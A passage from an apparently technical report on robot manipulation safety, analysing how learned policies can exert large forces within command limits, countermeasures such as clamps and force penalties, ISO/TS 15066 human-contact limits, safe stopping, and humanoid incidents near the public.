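The final comparison should use total robot time, including stops, resets and repairs, because the number of training steps doesn't reflect the time that limits save. Suppose a robot without a tight limit needs an hour of motion to learn a task and triggers 15 protective stops that each take two minutes to clear. The total is 90 minutes. If the limit reduces the stops to two per hour of motion, the robot can take 40% more training steps and still finish in the same time.

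## Can a policy produce large forces while obeying its limits?

A policy can press very hard using only permitted commands, because most limits apply to position, step size or stiffness individually, while the force at a blocked tip depends on how these combine. Training encourages this whenever pushing harder achieves a rewarded result sooner.

In HIL-SERL, the policy earned its reward when an image classifier judged the task complete, regardless of how much force the robot used. This still discouraged rough handling of the memory card, because Luo and colleagues found that slightly too much force tilted the card in the gripper and caused failure. The same reward would not have discouraged rough handling of a sturdier part. Reinforcement learning also usually discounts later rewards, which favors speed. Luo and colleagues credit discounting for an average completion time of 5.4 seconds,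 compared with 9.6 seconds for imitation learning.

Suppose a peg has to slide 2 cm against 10 N of friction, and each newton beyond that adds 1 mm/s. The insertion takes 4 seconds at 15 N and half a second at 50 N. If success earns a reward of 1 that shrinks by 1% per step at 10 Hz, the policy receives 0.67 for pushing at 15 N and 0.95 for pushing at 50 N. Training therefore favors 50 N, which the example arm can produce with a setpoint only 5 cm ahead of the tip.

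### A target behind a surface

When the example arm touches a surface, it pushes with 10 N for each centimetre between its tip and the setpoint. Commanding a position beyond the surface therefore commands a force. A workspace box limits that force only by limiting how far past the surface the setpoint can go. If an engineer places the floor of the box 5 cm below the tabletop to allow for calibration errors, the policy can press on the table with up to 50 N.

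Designers can't forbid such targets, because wiping a board requires one. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that contact tasks often tolerate a deliberate position error in exchange for a regulated force. If the stiffness is fixed, the policy can choose that force only by adjusting the position error. Bogdanovic and colleagues saw this when they penalized their hopping robot for setting targets that its joints failed to reach. The fixed-stiffness policies hardly changed their targets, because they needed the error to push off the ground.

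A log of commands doesn't show whether pressure is useful or harmful. If a policy wipes a board with 20 N by placing its setpoint 2 cm behind the surface, a designer can tighten the offset limit and see when cleaning gets worse. If 1 cm cleans equally well, half of the force was unnecessary. The designer can also move the board 1 cm closer. A policy that regulates force will move its setpoint back by the same amount, whereas one that memorized a depth will press with 30 N. Force that continues for seconds without progress is another warning sign.

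*FORGE* (Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues, 2024) ran a similar test on a real Franka arm, but varied the controller's stiffness instead of the surface. The method trains assembly policies in simulation, gives them force readings and penalizes force above a chosen threshold. In the test, the arm inserted a peg nine times at each of five stiffness levels. Policies with force readings kept the contact force consistently low, while policies without them often exceeded the 7.5 N threshold at the higher stiffness levels, where the same offset produced more force.

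Training in simulation can accidentally teach a policy to aim behind surfaces. In *Learning Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation Skills via Privileged Action* (2025), the policy first trained without collisions between the robot and the table. When the researchers restored these collisions, the policy often still commanded motions through the tabletop. Even with collisions switched on, simulated parts can overlap slightly, and a policy can exploit that. In *IndustReal* (2023), Tang, Lin and colleagues discarded training episodes in which a peg sank more than 1 mm into its socket's walls and gave less weight to episodes with smaller overlaps. Their policies then succeeded about 85% to 88% of the time in simulation, compared with at most 40% when they ignored the overlap or used only one of the two corrections. Real parts don't overlap, so on hardware the same behavior would leave the setpoint inside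 solid material and produce force.

### Steps that add up

A 2 cm limit on each action doesn't prevent large forces if each step is added to the previous setpoint, because the steps accumulate when something blocks the arm. After ten 2 cm steps towards a wall, the example arm presses with 200 N, compared with 20 N if each step is added to the measured pose. Releasing the accumulated push takes another ten steps, or one second at 10 Hz, because the setpoint has to return to the wall. Without accumulation, a single step away from the wall ends the push.

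A policy can produce large forces even with small steps. Suppose a calibration error places the goal 1 mm below the real surface, and the policy, running at 60 Hz, commands the missing millimetre at every step. If these commands accumulate, the arm presses with 60 N after one second and 120 N after two.

Designers accept this risk because accumulation helps an arm overcome friction. If the example arm has 10 N of friction and the policy commands steps of 5 mm from the measured pose, the spring pulls with only 5 N and the arm never moves. If the steps accumulate, the pull reaches 15 N at the third step and the arm starts moving. Tang and colleagues used this method, which they call a policy-level action integrator, on a real Franka arm and reduced the remaining position error to about 2 mm. The same policy left a much larger error when they added its actions to the measured pose. The arm's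 own impedance controller, without a learned policy, left 4.45 mm.

Adding up the steps acts much like the integral term in an ordinary feedback controller. It has the same weakness, called windup, in which the sum keeps growing when something prevents the arm from responding. The method responds to a table blocking the arm exactly as it responds to friction. Tang and colleagues warn that windup in contact can make the arm unstable, and they derive a variant that clamps the accumulated offset.

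Noseworthy and colleagues compared FORGE with IndustReal in real-robot tests of three assembly tasks. IndustReal's accumulating policies reached average peak forces of 20 to 22 N across the tasks, compared with 13 to 15 N for FORGE. The team had adjusted the accumulation so that both methods could command similar maximum forces. However, the IndustReal policies received no force readings and trained without a force penalty, so accumulation may explain little of the difference.

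### Stiffness and offset together

Suppose a designer wants the example arm to be stiff for precise work and soft for long, cautious reaches. The policy can choose a stiffness between 200 and 1,000 N/m and an offset of up to 10 cm. The highest stiffness with a 2 cm offset produces 20 N, as does the lowest stiffness with a 10 cm offset. But the policy can also combine the highest stiffness with the longest offset, which produces 100 N. An untrained policy that picks both values at random would exceed 20 N about 60% of the time.

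Limiting the offset to 2 cm at every stiffness would keep the force at 20 N but reduce the soft spring's strongest push to 4 N. It's better to limit the product. With stiffness $K$ and a force limit $F_{max}$, the permitted offset is

$$|e| \le \frac{F_{max}}{K}$$

which allows 2 cm at 1,000 N/m and 10 cm at 200 N/m.

In simulation, the hopper of Bogdanovic and colleagues pushed off by combining distant targets with low stiffness. When the team penalized unreachable targets, the hopper raised its stiffness for the push instead and hopped about as well as before, so the original reward did little to favor either combination.

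The combinations behave differently when contact ends. At a force $F$, the spring stores

$$E = \frac{F^2}{2K}$$

so a 20 N push stores 0.2 J at 1,000 N/m and 1 J at 200 N/m. If the obstacle suddenly gives way, the soft arm releases five times as much energy and lunges up to 10 cm. On the other hand, an unexpected 1 cm rise in the table adds only 2 N to the soft arm's push but 10 N to the stiff arm's. A limit on the product caps the steady force in both cases but not the energy behind it.

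### Staying at a bound or switching between two

A command can stay saturated indefinitely without exceeding its limit. With the offset clipped at 30 mm, the example arm can press on a fixture with 30 N until the episode ends. A joint half a metre away holds 15 Nm the whole time, and its motor heats up roughly in proportion to the square of that torque.

A policy that switches between its command bounds can produce force peaks above the static limit. Suppose it lifts the tip at full command for 0.3 seconds, drives it down for 0.7 seconds, and repeats. The spring force stays within the static limit of 30 N, and damping of 110 N per m/s holds the speed to 0.27 m/s. But if the tip strikes a surface with a stiffness of 100,000 N/m at that speed, the first peak is about 150 N, five times the static limit, and the impact repeats every second. A 10 Hz policy that reverses its command at every step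 loads the gears back and forth 18,000 times an hour.

Policies often settle at their bounds, as the previous section explains. The closest documented case on real hardware involves rapid changes in the command rather than saturation. In early tests, the hopper policies of Bogdanovic and colleagues changed their outputs so quickly that they set off unwanted oscillations in the robot. The simulation had not reproduced the flexibility and delays that caused these oscillations. The penalty on unreachable targets also solved this problem, because it discouraged rapid jumps in the target position.

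The same hardware tests show that the safe range of stiffness depends on what the robot is doing. Policies with a fixed gain of 6 or more were unstable, but the variable-stiffness policy reached a gain of 10 and stayed stable. It used such high gains only when needed, for example while the leg was pushing off, and a loaded leg tolerates more stiffness than one in the air.

### Force hidden in demonstrations

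A policy can also learn by imitation to press hard. Suppose a person wipes a board by remote control and sends the arm a target 2 cm behind the surface. The arm's tip stops at the surface and presses with 20 N. Only the recorded commands contain the 2 cm offset, so a policy trained on them reproduces the force, even though nobody labelled the offset as force. A policy trained on the recorded motion follows the surface without pressing, so it doesn't clean the board. In *IMPACT* (2026), for example, an imitation policy outputs a sequence of target poses, and an impedance controller turns the gap between each target and the arm into force.

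The hidden force also depends on the stiffness of the arm that made the recording. If that was 300 N/m, a 20 N push needed an offset of 6.7 cm. The same offset on the example arm produces 67 N. Lee and colleagues tested a policy that copied recorded commands on real robots. It moved a box successfully in 98% of trials on the arm that recorded the data, but in only 18% on another unit of the same model. These rates don't show whether the second arm pressed harder.

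Even in free space, the arm moves less than commanded, so Lee and colleagues train their policy to predict displacement. A small linear model, the Action Adapter, converts each displacement into a command for the particular robot. Without this conversion, the arm consistently stopped short and failed every task when they tested transfer between different types of robot.

The adapter keeps learning while the robot works, which could bring accumulation back. Along one axis, let $\Delta p$ be the displacement that the policy wants and $\Delta p_{obs}$ the one that the arm achieves. The adapter commands $u = w\,\Delta p + b$, then updates its two parameters:

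$$\varepsilon = w\,\Delta p_{obs} + b - u, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \mu\,\varepsilon\,\Delta p_{obs}, \qquad b \leftarrow b - \mu\,\varepsilon$$

If an obstacle holds the tip still, $\Delta p_{obs}$ is zero, so $w$ stays the same and $b$ grows by $\mu w\,\Delta p$ at every step. Lee and colleagues set $\mu$ to 0.2. The example arm earlier covered about 2.7 cm of a commanded 5 cm, which corresponds to a $w$ of 1.85. If $b$ starts at zero and the policy keeps outputting 2 cm, the command grows from 3.7 cm to 11.1 cm after ten updates, and the force grows from 37 N to 111 N. This happens even if the controller adds every command to the measured pose. These figures come from the update rule, not from an observed failure. Clipping the adapter's output would stop the growth.

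### Documented cases and calculated ones

The table separates what researchers have reported from what follows only from the equations.

| Source of force | Real robot | Simulator | Calculated for the example arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target behind a surface | Policies without a force penalty always let a nut slip out of the gripper (Noseworthy and colleagues) | Policies kept pushing into a restored tabletop | 50 N at a setpoint 5 cm deep |
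| Accumulated steps | Higher peaks with IndustReal's policies, for several possible reasons | No direct case | 200 N after ten steps |
| Stiffness times offset | No direct case | Hopper with distant targets and low stiffness | 100 N from two permitted values |
| Held or alternating commands | Oscillations in the hopper from rapidly changing commands | Oscillating contact forces from a fixed-stiffness arm | Repeated peaks of 150 N |
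| Copied commands | Success fell on a second arm, with no force figures | No direct case | 67 N instead of 20 N |

The documented problems on real robots are dropped parts, failed tasks and vibration. Every force above 25 N in this section is calculated. The calculations are still useful for design because they use the same spring law as the controllers, but they don't show how often a trained policy produces such forces.

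### Do the counter-measures work?

Limiting the product of stiffness and offset caps the steady push from a distant target, but the limit must apply to the controller's stored setpoint as well as its output. If the stored setpoint has accumulated to 20 cm inside a wall and the controller clips only the force, to 20 N, the policy has to retreat by nine 2 cm steps before the force starts to fall. *Physical AI* lists three standard ways to prevent this buildup, called windup. The controller can clamp the accumulated sum, feed back the difference between the requested and applied command, or stop accumulating when the actuator saturates.

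Limiting each axis separately also allows a total force above the per-axis limit. If the limit is 20 N on each of three axes, the arm can push diagonally with about 35 N. To prevent this, the limit has to apply to the magnitude of the force vector.

Anchoring each action to the measured pose prevents accumulation but gives up its advantage against friction. A leak offers a compromise. Let $\ell$ be the setpoint's lead over the measured pose. At each step the controller removes a share $\lambda$ of the lead before adding the new action:

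$$\ell_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,\ell_t + a_t$$

With $\lambda = 0$ the steps accumulate fully, and with $\lambda = 1$ the controller adds each action to the measured pose. When an obstacle blocks the arm, the lead approaches at most $a_{max}/\lambda$, where $a_{max}$ is the largest permitted step. The next table applies this to the example arm with steps of 2 cm. The last column assumes 10 N of friction and a policy that always commands the remaining distance to its goal.

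| Leak $\lambda$ | Force after ten blocked steps | Eventual force | Distance from the goal at which friction stops the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 N | No limit | 0 mm |
| 0.1 | 130 N | 200 N | 1 mm |
| 0.5 | 40 N | 40 N | 5 mm |
| 1 | 20 N | 20 N | 10 mm |

A weak leak therefore protects little during a long push, while a strong one brings back most of the friction error.

A hard clamp on the lead avoids most of this tradeoff. With full accumulation and a maximum lead of 2 cm, the example arm can still overcome 10 N of friction but never pulls with more than 20 N. Despite its name, the "Leaky PLAI" variant from Tang and colleagues works this way. *Potential-Field Action Representation for Reinforcement Learning in Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) uses a similar design. Its policy shapes a field that determines the setpoint's velocity, which the controller caps and integrates. The controller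 also keeps the setpoint inside the workspace and within a fixed distance of the measured position. Because the stiffness is fixed, this also bounds the product of stiffness and lead. The clamp doesn't prevent the repeated impacts described above, since 30 mm of lead was enough to cause them.

Force penalties work on the policy's incentives instead. FORGE adds this term to the reward:

$$-\beta\,\max\left(0,\;\lVert F\rVert - F_{th}\right)$$

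Here $F$ is the contact force, $F_{th}$ the threshold and $\beta$ the penalty per newton above the threshold. *Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) bases its training objective on the same idea.

Noseworthy and colleagues trained policies with and without the penalty and ran them on the real arm. Each table entry covers 45 trials and gives the mean force, average peak force and success rate.

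| Policy | Peg insertion | Gear insertion |
|---|---|---|
| With penalty, medium stiffness | 5.5 N / 12.8 N / 84% | 8.0 N / 15.1 N / 98% |
| Without penalty, medium stiffness | 10.7 N / 16.6 N / 71% | 9.5 N / 15.7 N / 73% |
| Without penalty, low stiffness | 6.9 N / 11.9 N / 64% | 6.5 N / 11.0 N / 82% |

At the same stiffness, the penalty nearly halved the mean force on the peg and lowered the peak by about a quarter, but it barely changed the peak on the gear. A softer controller without the penalty produced lower peaks than the penalty did on both tasks, but it succeeded less often. Lowering the stiffness is therefore the better first step for an engineer who mainly wants to protect a part from peak forces. The penalty's clearest benefit was that policies could keep forces fairly low and still complete the task.

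A penalty also discourages large forces without preventing them. In the peg example at the start of this section, suppose the threshold is 20 N. If $\beta$ is below about 0.0009 per newton per step, the time saved by pressing with 50 N outweighs the penalty, and training still favors the hard push. Above that value, training favors staying at 20 N. This value of $\beta$ depends on the discount, the friction and the reward for success, so a penalty that works on one task can fail on another.

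### Limits that the policy sets for itself

Some designs let the policy choose the settings that protect against large forces. Martín-Martín and colleagues let it choose the stiffness, and the model in *Contact Harness* can change its soft force limit. In *GenCHiP* (Burns, Jain and colleagues, 2024), a language model wrote code for a UR5e arm with a wrist force sensor. The model chose a target pose, a stiffness for each direction, and force or position thresholds for ending a movement. Its instructions described the expected range of each value.

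Burns and colleagues warn that with plain position commands, a target a few millimetres too deep can cause high forces, trigger faults or break the robot. When the model could also choose compliance and stopping conditions, it performed more than three times as well on average on their insertion, cable and connector tasks.

However, a limit that the policy can raise doesn't protect against large forces when training favors raising it. If a policy may set its own force limit anywhere between 5 and 50 N, and the task resembles the peg example, training will push the limit to 50 N. The real limit for deciding what the arm may touch is then 50 N.

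Noseworthy and colleagues tested a procedure that raises a limit automatically. A snap-fit buckle needed 15 N to close, but the robot started with a threshold of 7.5 N. Whenever the policy failed to predict success, the program raised the threshold by 5 N and tried again, for up to three attempts. The buckle closed in all ten trials, nine times on the third attempt, at a threshold of 17.5 N. In the remaining trial it closed on the second attempt, at 12.5 N, so the policy must have pressed harder than its threshold allowed.

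In two of the ten trials, the buckle had closed but the policy didn't detect it. Without a cap on attempts, the program would have raised the threshold again and pressed harder on the closed buckle. A limit that rises after failure therefore needs reliable detection of success, and a fixed maximum in case detection fails.

A single threshold also did not work well for the whole task. When the starting positions varied more and the threshold was high enough from the start, the robot succeeded in only six of ten trials because the part slipped in an unstable grip. Noseworthy and colleagues conclude that the robot should use little force until the buckle is aligned, then more.

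One way to combine these findings is to let the policy lower its limit at any time but raise it only when a separate check, such as a measurement of alignment, confirms that the situation calls for more force. The controller would return the limit to its low default after each attempt. A fixed cap on stiffness times offset, which neither the policy nor its training code can change, would still apply if the alignment check were wrong.

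## Which hazards remain when every limit holds?

A policy can obey every limit on its commands, never command a large force, and still hurt someone or break something, because the limits restrict the wrong quantity. For example, limiting the force at the arm's tip doesn't make its elbow safe, and no force limit prevents the arm from spilling hot coffee on someone's hand.

### The arm behind the gripper

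A workspace box usually restricts only one point between the fingertips. An arm with seven joints can hold that point still while its elbow swings through a wide arc. Talwar and colleagues saw a smaller version of the problem when their gripper's body hit the table even though the fingertips stayed inside the box.

A link can also press harder than the tip. A 30 mm clip on the setpoint limits the example arm to 30 N at the tip. If the tip is 80 cm from the shoulder axis, the shoulder exerts 24 Nm to produce that force. If the upper arm pins something 15 cm from the axis, the same torque presses on it with 160 N.

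Shaw, Abbatematteo and Konidaris (2021), in *RMPs for Safe Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Manipulation*, addressed this gap in VICES, whose policies control only the tip. They kept the policy's actions and added collision avoidance underneath, using Riemannian motion policies (RMPs), a method for combining several desired motions according to changing weights. The software tracks points along every link and requests braking whenever one of them approaches an obstacle. If both requests concern a single direction, the result is their weighted average:

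$$\ddot x = \frac{a_{tip} + m\,a_{brake}}{1+m}, \qquad m = \frac{v^2}{r^4}$$

Here $a_{tip}$ is the acceleration that the policy's command calls for, $a_{brake}$ is the braking, $v$ is the speed towards the obstacle and $r$ is the distance to it. At 0.5 m/s, braking has a weight of 0.25 at a distance of 1 m, 4 at 0.5 m and 2,500 at 0.1 m. The policy's control therefore falls from nearly full in open space to almost none just before a collision. A point moving away from the obstacle gets no braking.

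Shaw and colleagues trained VICES with and without avoidance on a simulated seven-joint arm, ten times per task. They then placed two spheres at random in the workspace and ran the best policy of each kind 100 times. Each cell gives the result for VICES alone, then with avoidance.

| Task | Runs with a collision | Runs that passed a joint limit | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path following | 56 / 25 | 44 / 22 | 7,864 / 6,847 |
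| Door opening | 61 / 5 | 36 / 11 | 1,703 / 1,051 |
| Block pushing | 93 / 19 | 0 / 0 | 1,755 / 1,740 |

A run ended at the first collision or joint-limit violation, and all 100 path-following runs with VICES alone ended this way. The avoidance layer reduced reward the most on the door task, by 38%, because it resisted the posture the ordinary policy had learned for opening the door, with the robot's elbow pointing straight up. In path following, the layer made learning faster because fewer training episodes ended early.

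The software knew the exact position and shape of every obstacle, which a camera on a real robot can't always provide. Shaw and colleagues also report that the weights needed intensive tuning and that the method has no formal guarantee. A simpler measure is to limit the elbow separately. The UR10e arm used for collision tests in *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2020) had elbow limits of 0.75 m/s and 120 N. Such limits need no map of the obstacles, but they slow the whole arm whenever the elbow has to move quickly, and they don't cover the other links.

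### What the gripper holds

A push of 5 N from a rubber fingertip is harmless. If a knife edge 0.02 mm wide touches the skin along 10 mm, the same push produces a pressure of 2,500 N/cm², more than ten times the limit for the back of the hand given below. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* quotes Roberta Nelson Shea of Universal Robots, who asks whether a force-limited robot that handles a knife is still acceptable beside people. A glass that breaks creates the same hazard without warning, because the contact area shrinks to a sharp edge while the measured force stays the same.

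Hot liquid can injure someone without any contact force. An arm that tips a cup over a person's hand may stay within every limit on force, speed and position. The liquid can spill even if the arm holds the cup level. When the arm brakes at a steady 5 m/s², the rate used in earlier examples, the surface of the liquid tilts by 27 degrees. In a cup 8 cm wide, the liquid rises 2 cm at one side, so a cup filled to within 1 cm of the rim spills.

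These hazards need rules that depend on the task. A rule for cups could limit tilt to a few degrees and acceleration to 1 m/s², which keeps the liquid from rising more than half a centimetre. Moving the cup 30 cm then takes at least 1.1 seconds instead of 0.5. For edged tools, DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) recommends turning the edges away from the operator during travel and using padding and elastic grippers. A rule about orientation restricts how the arm can rotate, so the arm may be unable to put the tool down in some places it could otherwise reach.

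The rules also depend on recognizing what the robot is holding. If the camera system misidentifies a knife as a spatula, the robot applies the wrong rule, and no force limit compensates for the mistake. An engineer can avoid relying on recognition by keeping dangerous objects out of the robot's reach, but then the robot can't do tasks such as cooking. ISO (2025) excludes loads such as molten metal and acids from the scope of ISO 10218-2, so complying with that standard doesn't establish whether a robot may carry them near people.

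### Errors that shift the limits

Every software limit relies on numbers that can be wrong. If the robot's coordinate frame is tilted by one degree, a workspace floor that matches the table near the base is 1.4 cm too low at a reach of 80 cm. The example arm can then press on the table there with 14 N while its setpoint stays inside the box.

Payload errors can affect several limits at once. An arm that estimates contact force from its joint torques first subtracts the payload weight entered in its settings. If the arm picks up a 1 kg tool that nobody has entered, the tool's 10 N weight cancels part of the upward force from a table, so a stop set to 40 N triggers only when the arm presses down with 50 N. The tool also raises the arm's effective mass at the tip from 3 to 4 kg, so the arm hits with a third more kinetic energy at any given speed.

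The opposite error can be worse. If the arm drops a 3 kg load but its settings still include that load, the gravity compensation keeps pushing upward with 29 N. At a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, the tip rises to 2.9 cm above its setpoint. Clipping the setpoint doesn't limit this force, because the controller adds gravity compensation separately from the spring force.

After every grasp, the robot can hold still for two seconds and compare its joint torques with the expected load. Over 200 grasps, these checks add just under seven minutes. Touching the table gently at three points before each session would reveal a tilted frame, but not a fixture moved later. Force estimates need checking against a known weight. DGUV lists worn joints and brakes, repairs and program changes among the reasons contact forces drift, and calls for inspections at least once a year that include these forces.

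### How hard may a robot touch a person?

The 2016 technical specification ISO/TS 15066 gives force and pressure limits for different parts of the body. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 incorporated these limits unchanged as its Annex M. The annex is guidance, not a requirement, but the gripper manufacturer Robotiq describes the annex's limits as the industry benchmark.

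A contact has to stay within both the pressure limit and the force limit. The pressure limits come from a University of Mainz study that measured the pressure at which 100 adults began to feel pain at 29 points on the body. According to DGUV, each pressure limit corresponds to the third quartile of the recorded values, so about three quarters of the participants began to feel pain at or below the pressure the specification permits. The force limits come from a review of 180 published sources and mark the onset of very minor injuries. For contacts shorter than half a second, both limits double, except at the head and face, where the specification makes no allowance for brief impacts.

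To turn a force limit into a speed limit, the specification treats a collision as two masses with a spring between them. A robot with effective mass $m_R$ moves at speed $v$ and hits a resting body part with effective mass $m_H$. The tissue between them has stiffness $k$. When the tissue is most compressed, both masses move at the same speed, which conservation of momentum sets at

$$v_* = \frac{m_R}{m_R+m_H}\,v$$

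The kinetic energy lost by that moment is stored in the tissue. If $F$ is the peak force, then

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{m_R\,m_H}{m_R+m_H}\,v^2 = \frac{F^2}{2k}$$

Solving for the speed at which the peak just reaches the limit $F_{max}$ gives

$$v_{max} = \frac{F_{max}}{\sqrt{k}}\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{m_R}+\frac{1}{m_H}}$$

It doesn't matter how strongly the two bodies rebound, as Zanella and colleagues point out, because the force peaks before they separate.

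A trapped body part can't recoil, so Zanella and colleagues recommend treating its mass as infinite, which removes the term $1/m_H$ and lowers the permitted speed. They note that the specification doesn't state this case explicitly. The next table shows the permitted speeds for the example arm with and without this term, using the doubled force limit for the first impact. The tissue stiffness and mass for each body region come from Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*.

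| Body part | Sustained force | Sustained pressure | Top speed, free to recoil | Top speed, trapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 190–300 N/cm² | 1.45 m/s | 0.59 m/s |
| Lower arm and wrist | 160 N | 180–190 N/cm² | 1.46 m/s | 0.92 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 120–170 N/cm² | 1.06 m/s | 1.02 m/s |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 140 N/cm² | 1.32 m/s | 1.27 m/s |
| Lower leg | 130 N | 210–220 N/cm² | 0.62 m/s | 0.61 m/s |
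| Face | 65 N | 110 N/cm² | No allowance | No allowance |

Trapping matters most for the hand, which has an effective mass of only 0.6 kg and normally moves when struck. The specification assigns the lower leg the mass of the whole body, because a standing person can't pull it back quickly, so trapping hardly changes the result.

The formula only roughly predicts the force a real arm exerts. Svarny and colleagues drove two commercial arms down 934 times onto a force gauge that was fixed to a table and imitated the back of a hand. At the same speed, the peak force varied by more than 100% across the workspace. For the UR10e at 0.3 m/s, the formula predicts 318 N everywhere. The model they fitted to their measurements gives about 390 N at 70 cm from the base and 14 cm up, but only 210 N at 89 cm out and 46 cm up. Engineers who rely on the formula alone may therefore set a speed that is too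 high in one place and needlessly low in another.

Measurements are harder to apply to a policy that is still learning. DGUV asks for new measurements after a change of program, and a training run changes the policy thousands of times. DGUV also forbids relying on any limit that isn't a certified safety function. A team would therefore have to measure with the clipping in its Python wrapper switched off, or assume the worst force and speed that the certified limits allow.

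### A hand trapped against the table

The example arm has a 30 mm clip on its setpoint and a stop at 40 N, the payload-based threshold that Martín-Martín and colleagues used. It is descending at 1 m/s, and someone's hand is on the table below the gripper.

The first peak reaches 474 N, above the 280 N that the specification allows for a brief contact. Measured force passes 40 N about half a millisecond after first touch, and the peak follows roughly 9 ms later. With a torque-rate limit like Franka's, a joint could slow the tip by only about 3% in that time. The stop triggers correctly but too late to prevent the peak. If the same hand were free to recoil, the peak would be 194 N, within the limit.

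If the arm keeps pressing after the impact, the clip holds the force at 30 N, well below the hand's sustained limit of 140 N, but the pressure may still be too high. A gripper edge 10 mm long and 1 mm wide, pressing with 30 N, produces 300 N/cm², above the limit of 190 to 200 N/cm² for the back of the hand. According to DGUV, this is why clamping pressure is usually the deciding factor.

A payload-based threshold also rises with the size of the arm. For an arm that can carry 16 kg, the same rule would give a threshold of 157 N, which exceeds the hand's force limit even if the arm moves too slowly for impact to matter.

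The remedies are to slow down near surfaces and to round or pad the edges. Below 0.59 m/s, the first force peak stays within 280 N. Svarny and colleagues apply the sustained limit of 140 N to the first peak as well, which would halve the allowed speed to about 0.3 m/s. For their two heavier arms, this gave speed limits of 0.13 and 0.16 m/s, so a 50 cm movement takes more than three seconds.

Padding spreads the force over a larger area, but experts disagree about how much speed that justifies. Zanella and colleagues calculate that doubling the contact area from 1 to 2 cm² permits twice the speed. DGUV insists on limiting the force as well, because a soft, wide contact can still overload deeper tissue. DGUV's rule is safer for a hand, because the permitted pressure over 2 cm² would mean a force of at least 380 N.

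Keeping people and the robot apart avoids contact altogether, but the robot must stop whenever somebody has to reach in. An extra one-minute stop for each of the 30 interventions in the run by Fang and colleagues would have added half an hour.

### When stopping causes harm

Most protective systems respond to danger by stopping the robot, but stopping is safe only if the robot is safe at rest. If an arm without brakes loses power while holding a 2 kg load half a metre above a table, its 3 kg tip and the load fall. They hit the table at 3.1 m/s with about 25 J, nearly 300 times the energy of the example arm moving at 0.25 m/s. A gripper that needs power to stay closed also drops whatever it is holding when the power fails.

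Brakes keep the arm from falling but can keep a person trapped. DGUV therefore requires a way for trapped people to free themselves, such as a switch that releases the brakes. If the arm is above the hand, releasing the brakes puts the arm's weight on the hand, so the person has to be able to push the arm away. Alternatively, the arm can back off by itself. In tests by Svarny and colleagues, a UR10e did this after each impact, whereas a KUKA arm kept oscillating against the gauge. To back off, the arm needs free space behind it and motors that stay on.

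iTeh's *Robotics*, an overview of ISO 10218-2:2025, lists power loss, position holding and the prevention of trapping among the things designers must address for industrial robots. Brakes and grippers that stay closed without power partly meet these requirements, but they add weight and cost.

A legged robot has no equally simple solution, because it falls when its motors switch off. A 35 kg humanoid whose centre of mass drops by 60 cm releases about 206 J. If it is 1.3 m tall and topples like a rigid pole, its head hits the floor at 6.2 m/s. An emergency button that only cuts the power is therefore dangerous to anyone standing close. To stop safely, the robot has to keep balancing until it has crouched or sat down. This makes its balance software part of the stop, and that software is much harder to certify as a safety function than a switch. In a laboratory, an overhead tether catches the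 robot but restricts where it can walk.

Kojima and colleagues argue that an emergency stop may be enough in a closed factory cell but not in a home or café, where the robot and the people around it still have to recover. Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and found that interest in control methods that cope with falls and hardware faults is growing, but that work on safety standards lags behind the technology.

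### Humanoids near the public

*The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026) reported in June 2026 that a humanoid performing martial arts at an amusement park in Xinjiang, China, hit a kindergarten boy in the abdomen with a spinning kick when he leaned towards it. Local media identified the robot as a Unitree G1. The boy was reportedly not seriously injured. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) adds that engineers said the robot functioned "as intended". If so, the kick shows that a robot can hurt someone without malfunctioning. Lim also mentions that a G1's swinging arm injured a child during a dance in Shanxi Province in March 2026.

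Lim puts the G1's kicking force at about 100 N but doesn't explain how it was measured. That is below the 110 N that ISO/TS 15066 allows for sustained force on an adult's abdomen, and less than half of what it allows for brief contact. The comparison isn't very reassuring, because the pain study behind the specification tested only adults. The 100 N figure may also be too low for an impact. With the specification's values for the abdomen, a foot with an effective mass of 2 kg would produce 100 N at only 0.7 m/s, and a spinning kick is probably much faster.

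Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI, makes more serious but unproven claims in a lawsuit against the company. He alleges that its robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull and that one cut a quarter-inch gash into a steel refrigerator door during a malfunction. Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that Figure calls the allegations false and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance.

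These cases are weak evidence about how often humanoids injure people, since none of the reports includes a measured contact force or a count of hours in use. But the accidents with the two children suggest that the missing measure was keeping people and robots apart. ISO 10218-2 doesn't supply that measure, because its scope excludes places open to the public. According to the summary by ISS (2025), Serbia's standards body, the standard also excludes the mobility of robots mounted on mobile platforms.

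If a child runs at 2 m/s toward a robot that needs half a second to end a kick and regain its balance, the robot must detect the child at least 1 m before the child comes within reach of its foot. If the foot reaches 70 cm, the robot needs 1.7 m of clear space on every side. At a show, a barrier can keep people that far away. In a home, a robot that pauses whenever someone comes within 1.7 m could hardly hand anyone a cup, so it would need slower motion and contact limits suited to the people who live there, including children.
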